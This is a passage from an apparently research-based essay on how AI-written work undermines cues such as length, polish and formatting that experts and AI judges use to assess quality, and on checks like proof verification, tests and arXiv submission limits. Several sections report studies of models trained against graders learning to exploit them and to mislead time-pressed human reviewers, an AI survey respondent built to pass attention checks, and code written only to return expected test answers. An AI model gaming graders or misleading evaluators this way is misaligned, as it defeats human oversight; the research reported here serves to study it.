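They then set the length term to zero to estimate the win rate if both answers had been equally long. This narrowed the range of the baseline's win rates to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised the ranking's correlation with the one on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98.

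A developer could exploit this kind of correction by cutting answers short wherever the model does badly, so that the formula would attribute the bad results to length. Dubois and colleagues added a term that makes this harder. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the correction may also mislead if a model never gives short answers, because there are no data on how its short answers would perform.

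Human voters are also swayed by length, so Chatbot Arena is an imperfect standard. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added length and formatting to the formula that turns votes into rankings. With this correction, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. A later version of the analysis, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, reports a coefficient of 0.238 for length, about eight times the next largest formatting coefficient, 0.029 for headings. Li and colleagues warn that longer answers may also be better, in which case the correction removes credit a model deserved. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a newer leaderboard with a similar correction that also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load.

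By 2026 the preference for length had weakened in many judges, but the studies disagree about how much. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict on MT-Bench, at most 0.011 for any of their 21 models. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, on average 2.8 times as long. Llama 3.3 70B's share of verdicts for the longer answer was 44 percentage points higher than its share for the shorter one. Gemini 2.5 Pro also favored the longer answer, by 40 points, while Claude Sonnet 4 favored the shorter one by 12.

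Both studies tested Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the difference can't be due to the choice of models. Ordinary answer pairs differ in many ways besides length, which can hide a preference for padding. Soumik's test is small but isolates the padding, so it is better evidence of whether graders prefer it.

Formatting had a larger effect. When two answers had the same content, four of Soumik's five judges strongly favoured the one with headings, bold type and lists. On 30 of the pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time.

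The newest judges can be biased the other way. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) gave older and newer judges pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, then altered one answer and asked again. The table shows the percentage-point change in the altered answer's share of verdicts.

| Alteration | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges from 2026 |
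|---|---|---|---|
| Padding in the worse answer | +13 | +2 | −4 to −1 |
| Padding in the better answer | +9 | −4 | −19 to −10 |
| Invented citation in the worse answer | +12 | −13 | −36 to −14 |
| Invented citation in the better answer | +6 | −14 | −39 to −32 |
| Emotional tone in the better answer | −16 | −61 | −77 to −55 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured answers with padding or a citation, as a hurried reader might. The 2026 judges, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, penalised both. Padding the worse answer had only a small effect, but this may understate the penalty, because that answer rarely won even without padding. Padding the better answer lowered its win rate by 10 to 19 points.

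Some of these penalties are justified. The citations were invented, and a few were absurd, such as one in which Nelson Mandela explains why a bird leaves its nest. Both answers in the padding test were correct and differed mainly in clarity, so padding may actually have made the better one worse. An angry or cheerful rewrite can also make an answer less clear. But the judges had instructions to ignore length, and nobody has yet checked whether they would also mark an answer down for citing a real source.

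### Survey checks that AI passes

Online survey firms pay people per questionnaire, so some participants click through without reading. To catch them, researchers include attention checks, such as an instruction to choose "strongly disagree". Passing used to be decent evidence that a person was reading the questions.

A language model processes every question, and its attention doesn't lapse as a survey goes on. The political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks in 6,000 trials (*The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, 2025). It used a memory of its earlier answers to keep its persona consistent.

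The checks can even raise the share of AI responses in a sample. Suppose AI produces 20 of 100 responses, and all 20 pass the checks, as do 85% of the human responses (invented figures). Researchers who keep only the responses that pass are left with 68 from people and 20 from AI, so the AI share rises from 20% to 23%.

Some older models would have failed a different kind of check, one that compares answers to opposite statements. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which three language models took a standard personality test and tended to agree both with statements and with their opposites. Average scores might not have revealed this. Sühr and colleagues explain that giving the same answer to every item produces a score near the middle of the scale, because some items are reverse-scored. Human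 averages are also near the middle, between 2.89 and 3.66 on a five-point scale in one large sample.

Researchers therefore need to look at how the answers relate to one another. Judging by Westwood's respondent, this will get harder, because an AI system that remembers its answers can avoid obvious contradictions.

### Training a model against the grader

Developers also use graders to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Any feature that raises the score becomes more common, even if it has nothing to do with quality.

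In the invented rubric, an answer with 3 cue points and 3 substance points can gain 3 more points from cues but only 1 from substance. Cues are also usually easier to add, so training will mostly add references and headings. Each round will weaken the link between cues and substance that justified the rubric.

AlpacaEval's leaderboard showed signs that developers had exploited the judge's bias toward long answers. After Dubois and colleagues corrected for length, the models that fell furthest were open-source ones trained on human feedback. However, these models may also have become wordy because people like long answers.

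In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested whether such training also fools people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give answers that people approve of. Participants had a few minutes to judge whether the model's answers to reading questions and programming tasks, from before and after RLHF, were correct. The model became no better at the tasks, but the share of its wrong answers that participants approved rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and 18.3 for the programs. Like most reviewers, the participants were short of time, and they might have done better with longer to check.

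That experiment used models that are now old, and later work suggests that a better grader helps. *RM-Bench* (2024) tested reward models (graders made for training) on pairs of a short, good answer and a long, bad one. Those that chose the good answer more often tended to produce trained models that relied less on length. This is a correlation between models, but we would expect it if models learn the grader's preferences.

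Training on a grader's scores can also instill a preference that an ordinary audit would miss. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models, cheap judges that return a probability for each option and write no explanation. When they added citations, claims about what most people prefer or emotional tone, or changed the order of the answers, the typical model kept its verdict but shifted its probability by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of the prompts. An audit that counted only changed verdicts would miss these shifts, but a developer who used the probability as a training reward would still be rewarding the cue.

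A model might learn the 2026 judges' dislikes in the same way. If trained against them, it would probably drop its padding, which is welcome, but it might also drop its citations, even real ones.

### The case for written rubrics

Six of the ten points in the invented rubric cause all of its problems. Without them, the human answer beats the AI answer 3 to 1. An item that tests substance directly, such as whether a program gives the right output, doesn't depend on how people usually write, so it has a good chance of working for any author.

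Walsh and Ivan built a grader on this principle for a test in which students describe how they would handle a difficult situation at work or in their studies. It uses language models to look for relevant behaviour, such as a suggestion for resolving a conflict. They altered 545 answers in ways that should not earn points. Writing out each answer twice lowered the average score from 3.11 to 2.82 on a five-point scale. With an older kind of scorer, the same change had raised the average by 0.93 on a six-point scale. Restating the scenario made answers 77% longer but left the score practically unchanged. Random errors in up to 30% of the characters, which make a sentence almost illegible to a person, also had practically no effect on the score.

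Adding a stock sentence about acting in a "respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner" did raise the average slightly, to 3.28. A model in training could learn to add such a sentence to every answer. The results show that the grader is resistant to padding, but because students wrote all the original answers, they don't show that scores mean the same thing for people and AI. Walsh and Ivan also work for the company that makes the test.

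Language models have become better at checking substance. Lukassen and colleagues replaced the reasoning in good answers with nonsense while leaving the final result correct. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its verdict in 62% of cases, and the five 2026 judges did so in 89% to 97%. The nonsense was easy to spot, though. One answer calculated the price of a magazine using the riddle of the Sphinx and a number of unicorn horns.

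Judges can also find faults that aren't there. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models correct and faulty versions of more than 700 programs, each with a description of its purpose. The models often rejected correct programs, and did so more often when they were also asked to explain and fix the problem. Jin and Chen suggest running both the original program and the proposed fix on tests, so that the verdict depends on the test results rather than the model's opinion.

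A written rubric also shows outsiders where the points come from, which an expert's overall impression rarely does. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) examines a study in which three readers marked 24 essays by language models and six by Korean school students out of 100. The AI essays averaged 71.79 and the students' 53.44. Spelling and suitable register, two of the 16 items, accounted for 44.7% of the gap. Every reader gave every AI essay full marks for spelling. Students did better on creativity of content, although the readers agreed much less on that item.

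This resembles the invented rubric, but the AI essays also scored higher for content overall, so they may have been better by most standards. The readers' rubric gave half its points to expression, while the national framework they based it on gives expression less than a quarter. A school that disagrees with the rubric's weighting can see it and change it.

Human markers also apply unwritten rules. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), university admissions staff gave much lower marks to essays they thought AI had very likely written. An automated scorer calibrated on human marks also rated those essays lower, but by less. The staff's suspicions matched the results of GPTZero's AI detector only about 70% of the time, so some applicants may have lost marks for writing that merely sounded like AI.

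Anyone can rerun the tests by Lukassen and colleagues on a new judge for a few dollars. Results from an older judge are a poor substitute, since padding and citations that raised an answer's score with GPT-3.5 Turbo now lower it.

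## Can experts adapt, and what can they check instead?

An expert who knows that polish is a poor guide to AI-written work could ignore it there and keep using it for human work, but only if they can tell the two apart.

### Recognising AI-written work

Most people can't reliably tell AI-generated text from human writing just by reading it. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and early 2026 in which people tried to distinguish AI-generated text, images or voices from human ones. Only 2 of the 24 results for text were clearly better than chance. Several studies tested specialists on material much like what they assess at work.

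| Readers | Material | Number of readers | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oral and maxillofacial surgeons | Full manuscripts in their field | 20 | 54% |
| Medical school admissions readers | Personal statements | 17 | 56% |
| Security professionals | Phishing material | 21 | 57% |
| University lecturers | Excerpts resembling German theses | 63 | 57% of AI texts, 64% of human texts |
| University English instructors | Translations into Arabic | 20 | 28% of machine translations |
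| Raters for a physical therapy programme | Personal statements | 2 | 97% and 99% |

The average across application statements, essays and manuscripts was 58%. In three of these studies, readers also tended to think the AI-written documents were better.

The review makes people look somewhat worse than they are, because Ramos calculates each margin of error from the number of readers and ignores how many texts each one read. Even the two physical therapy raters, who were almost always right, did not clearly beat chance by that method. The method is sensible for estimating how other raters would do, but it can't show that nobody has the skill.

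Some people can tell AI writing from human writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, collected 300 short non-fiction articles, half of them written by AI models. Four people who rarely or never used chatbots for writing read the first 60. They recognised 57% of the AI articles but also labelled about half of the human ones as AI, and rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. Five people who often used chatbots for writing read all 300 without training or feedback. They recognised 93% of the AI articles and mislabelled about 4% of the human ones, and their majority vote was wrong about only one article.

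The frequent users knew that models overuse words such as "testament" and "crucial" and make fewer grammatical errors than people do. The others assumed that models make more grammatical errors, and they treated any fancy word as a sign of AI. These results don't conflict much with the review's, because a surgeon's expertise is in surgery rather than in recognizing AI writing.

This kind of knowledge can go out of date, though. One of the five recognised only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, a model that OpenAI released during the study, and none of those it wrote with instructions to sound human. That reader had relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author.

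By late 2026, an editor could ask a model instead. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single document and asked who had written the prose and who had come up with the ideas. On a sample of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 was right about the prose 94% of the time and about the ideas 97% of the time. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 55% and 54%. False accusations were rare. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one of 9,687 English documents by people and about 0.5% of 812 newer news articles, some of which may have been AI-written. Checking 1,000 documents with GPT-6.1 Sol cost only $27.

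### Why knowing the author is not enough

Models were weakest on mixed work, where a person had the ideas and a model wrote or polished the text. Fable 5.2 identified such prose as AI-written only 81% of the time. Some of these errors are disagreements about what counts as AI prose. Desai and colleagues count any text that has passed through a model, but in the lightest edits of one dataset, the model had changed a median of 2% of the words.

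Plenty of ordinary writing now mixes human and AI work. Avasthi (2026) opens a blog post about scientific publishing by explaining that Claude organised a rant into a draft, which Avasthi then argued with and revised. Labelling that post "human" or "AI" would not describe it usefully or help a reader decide whether its argument is right.

Even a perfect detector would solve only part of the problem. In the invented example of 200 reports, it would let the reader trust polished human reports as before, which is fairer to their authors. But polish would still be nearly useless for judging the AI-written reports, so the reader would have to check those. The curl maintainers were in this position by April 2026, when almost every report they received involved AI.

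Knowing the author can also distort the judgment. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one small incident on a bus in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own version of each passage. They then asked 556 people and 13 AI models which version better matched the intended style. Some saw no authorship labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels.

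| Labels on the two passages | People who chose GPT-4's version | AI judges that chose GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The passages were the same in every row, but swapping the labels raised GPT-4's share by 13.7 percentage points among people and 34.3 among the AI judges. An editor who runs a detector first and passes the result to an AI reviewer may therefore get a harsher review of the same text.

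The labels for human authorship named Queneau, so his fame may explain some of the effect on people. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" and got similar results, but only with AI judges. Judges of literary style also have no right answer to weigh against the label. In the experiment with 385 developers, who judged code, an AI label made no detectable difference.

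### Checking the work itself

Experts can avoid the question of authorship by checking the work, or they can look for new cues. The table compares the main options.

| Option | What it observes | Main cost | How an author could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code, repeating an analysis, opening references, checking proofs by computer | The part of the work under test | Seconds for a reference, possibly months for an experiment | Leave the faults where nobody tests |
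| Limits on submissions | Only how many papers someone sends | Delays for productive authors | Have co-authors take turns |
| Track record, status, endorsements | The author's past work or contacts | Newcomers' chances | Add a well-known name |
| Live questioning | What a person understands | An hour or so of two people's time | Use hidden AI help in a remote interview |
| Draft histories | How the work supposedly came about | The author's privacy | Generate the history |
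| Counting web sources that match the claims | Agreement with what is online | Under half a minute of computing per short text | Plant or imitate sources |
| Sorting by AI | A model's opinion, or the evidence it finds | A small fee, and good work that it rejects | Write to suit the model |

Only the direct checks in the first row measure quality itself. The others rely on cues, except when an AI model finds evidence that a person can then check. Any of these cues could become as easy to produce as polish.

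Computer-checked proofs are the clearest case of a direct check. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so it makes no difference who wrote the proof or how well. Most of the work is translating the mathematics into a formal language. Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem the author claims to have proved, because the checker will also accept a valid proof of a slightly different statement.

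Running a program takes less preparation, but a test covers only the inputs that someone tries. A sorting function may pass every test and still fail on an empty list. An author who can see the tests can also write code that returns the expected answers and does nothing else, so at least some tests should stay private.

If an empirical paper's data and code are shared, a referee may need only minutes to repeat the analysis. This shows whether the numbers follow from the data, but not whether anyone collected the data properly or at all. To check that, somebody may have to run the experiment again, which can take as long as the original did. A referee might reasonably repeat the analysis for every paper and save new experiments for results that many people will rely on.

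References need two checks. Software can look up whether every cited work exists, which would have caught the invented references at NeurIPS. Someone still has to read the cited passage to see whether it supports the claim. Over time, editors will also learn less from the first check about how carefully a paper was written, because authors can run the same software before they submit. Their references will then be real, which is an improvement, but the rest of the paper may be as careless as before.

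### Limits, bans and reputations

Some institutions have instead set limits to replace the effort that AI removed. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month and three under consideration at a time. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) explains that people could once write papers only so fast, so volunteer moderators only had to restrain the few who submitted far more than that. The new rule is a stopgap until arXiv works out a reasonable rate for authors who use AI.

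arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support requests. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small share of authors send many low-quality papers. As a result, other people's papers can wait days or weeks. Moderators also saw more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more authors dividing one study into several articles.

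arXiv received about 42,000 papers in October, the first month under the limit, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This was another record, about 4% more than in September. Submissions had grown by roughly 3% a month over the previous two years, so the limit had no visible effect on the total.

This doesn't prove that the limit failed. Nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it, and one month is a short trial. The limit may also have divided moderators' time more fairly, which was one of its aims, but a monthly total can't measure that. It is easy to avoid, though, because it applies to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors. Telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, therefore expects large collaborations to have different co-authors submit their papers.

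A limit of two papers a month, including rejected ones, also does little to separate good authors from bad ones. Someone with five papers ready will probably send the best two, which helps, but someone with only weak papers can still send two every month. Avasthi objects that the rule ties the pace of published science to how much volunteers can read, even though researchers with AI tools and automated laboratories may now get real results in days.

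Penalties for bad work fit Spence's model better, because they fall mainly on careless authors. In May, arXiv announced a one-year ban for people who submit AI slop. Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) reports doubts about whether arXiv's staff could enforce the ban on so many papers.

A rough calculation suggests how much checking that would take. Suppose 4 of a paper's 40 references are invented. A moderator who looks up 5 at random has a 43% chance of finding at least one of them. Under the October limit, a year's ban deprives the author of up to 24 submissions, so if every paper is checked, the author risks losing about 10 submissions on average to gain one. If moderators check only one paper in 20, the expected loss drops to half a submission, which is less than the one gained. To deter the author, they would need to check about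 one paper in ten, or 4,000 a month, which is realistic for software but probably not for volunteers.

Other rules apply before anyone reads the paper. Since January 2026, new arXiv authors have needed an endorsement from an established author, where an academic email address used to be enough. An endorser has a reputation to lose and may read the paper first. But the rule makes posting harder for a capable newcomer who knows nobody in the field than for a careless professor. SocArXiv, a social science server, screened by topic instead. For about three months it turned away most papers about AI to relieve its moderators while it wrote a policy, according to its director (Cohen, 2026). That rule was easy to apply, but it excluded good papers about AI along with bad ones.

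Readers will probably start relying on reputation instead, even if no rule requires it, as employers on Freelancer.com did to a small extent with past reviews. A track record is evidence about past work, but people who earned their reputations before 2023 did so without language models, and a record of careful writing may not predict how carefully they check a model's output.

Journals and conferences often hide authors' names so that status can't influence referees, but that protection is weakening too. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 could name a co-author of 46% of recent papers on language technology from the text alone. It also named the writers of 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. The models mostly identify people whose writing is familiar to them. Opus 5.5 identified fewer than 2% of texts by authors it had reported as unfamiliar. An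 editor who asked a model who wrote an anonymous manuscript would therefore be more likely to learn the name of a well-known author than that of a newcomer.

### Questioning the author and recording the process

An examiner who talks to the author is judging a person again, and a few well-chosen questions can reveal a person's whole misunderstanding. For example, a student who let a model write a thesis may be unable to explain why the third chapter leaves out a group of patients. Such questions test whether the student understands the work, which is what a degree should certify. They are less useful to a journal, which needs to know whether the work is correct, because an author may explain a wrong result very well.

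The method takes an hour or more per author, so a maintainer who gets ten reports a day can't rely on it. It can also be unfair to people who are nervous or speak the language slowly. In an online interview, the person may be reading a model's answers aloud. In a small experiment that Ramos includes, 21 women chatted by text with either a person or an AI system. They identified their partner correctly 85% of the time if they knew it might be an AI, but only 52% if they didn't.

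Records of how someone worked are easier to collect. A document's history might show three weeks of false starts, or 4,000 words pasted in at once. But a person who drafts in another program also pastes in the finished text, and an AI agent could generate false starts on request. The time that applicants spent on proposals at Freelancer.com still predicted success in 2024, perhaps because employers couldn't see it. If the website displayed it, applicants would soon learn to inflate it by leaving the page open.

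Zhang and colleagues propose to record what supports a text instead of who wrote it. Their "provenance density" score starts by splitting the text into factual claims and searching the web for each. For every claim,

support = sum over websites of (reputation × match³),

where reputation is 1 for sites such as government and university pages, 0.1 for sites such as Reddit, and 0.5 for most others. Match is the share of the claim's keywords, mainly names, that appear in the search result. Cubing it means that a page with half the keywords counts for only an eighth as much as a full match. The score for the whole text is

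provenance density = (1 − c) × tanh(sum over claims of support^1.2 ÷ 5).

The tanh function keeps the result below 1. The system finds c by having the model answer the same question five times and measuring how often pairs of answers contradict each other.

Five claims, each with one fully matching, reputable source, get a score of 0.76 if the answers never conflict. Adding five claims with no source leaves the score at 0.76, because unsupported claims add nothing and the formula doesn't divide by the number of claims. Despite its name, the score measures the total amount of support, so a longer text has more chances to raise it.

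Their experiment with 81 readers tested an ideal version of the indicator, in which true summaries always appeared with a high score and fabricated ones with none. Readers rated the true summaries 8.08 out of 10 for truthfulness and the fabricated ones 3.93, a much larger gap than when they saw only a "Made with AI" banner (6.70 and 5.04). So people will follow an accurate indicator, and they would presumably follow an inaccurate one too.

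The real system is often wrong. Zhang and colleagues had it score 200 answers by a small OpenAI model, 41 of which another model judged to contain fabrications. They measured how often a fabricated answer scored worse than a sound one, where guessing gives 0.50. Using the web sources alone gave 0.47, and the complete formula gave 0.54. Checking whether the model contradicted itself did best, at 0.60, but this check can't catch a mistake the model makes every time.

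This may be partly because many web pages support popular misconceptions. Few support findings that are true but new, so the score is lower on average for recent events than for settled facts. Zhang and colleagues also list ways to cheat, such as imitating a trusted web address or writing claims too vague to contain any keywords. Their proposal is a good argument for showing readers the evidence for each claim, but a single number would just be one more cue.

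### Letting AI sort the pile

AI can also decide what experts look at first, as it did in Hugging Face's monitoring. The benefit depends on how often the model rejects real problems and how often it passes on false ones. In an invented example, 30 of 200 bug reports are real, and a model passes on 90% of the real ones and 30% of the rest. The maintainers then read 78 reports instead of 200, and 35% of those are real instead of 15%. They also miss three real vulnerabilities, and will not find out unless they sometimes read a sample of the rejected reports.

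A model that marks reports out of ten relies on its own cues, and the earlier experiments with padding and citations show how these differ between models. Desai and colleagues found a similar weakness in detection. Opus 5.5 sometimes treated an early date in a text as proof that the text was older than language models. When it did this with human texts that AI had rewritten or polished, its accuracy on the prose fell from 80% to 35%.

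Experts can more safely use the model to look for faults that a person can confirm, such as an input that crashes the program, a reference that doesn't exist, or two figures in a manuscript that can't both be right. If the model is wrong, the expert finds out in a minute or two, so this works even for an expert who doesn't trust the model. This check can't show that a manuscript is good, though, because a model that finds no faults may have missed some.

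### Work without a direct check

Proofs, calculations and programs with a clear purpose are the easiest work to check, because people can agree beforehand on what counts as a failure. Empirical papers are harder, because a referee can test the analysis but usually has to trust the data. Open-ended work, such as a philosophical argument, a policy proposal or a literature review, often has no test that settles whether it is good.

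Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* that even professionals may agree little about which texts are "slop". Three copy-editors judged the same 45 news articles and 10 short answers to questions. Their agreement on whether each text was slop, measured by kappa, ranged from −0.12 to 0.11, about the level of chance. They agreed much more on which passages had problems. Some of the text they marked was written by people. Language models trained to reason couldn't identify slop reliably either.

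The copy-editors also labelled particular faults. On a measure that allows for some labels being rare, they agreed fairly well about factual errors (0.75) but poorly about relevance (0.24) and structure (0.15). This would fit with facts being easier to check than relevance. But kappa, another measure of agreement, was below 0.2 for every fault, so the differences may partly reflect how often the editors used each label.

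A referee can still check parts of an argument by opening its sources, testing its figures, and seeing whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Editors could make this easier by asking authors to quote the passage that supports each important claim, since a reader can search for a quotation in seconds. It is harder to notice an objection that the author left out, or to decide whether the question was worth asking. For that, the referee has to know the subject and think the argument through, which takes about as long whether a person or an AI wrote it.
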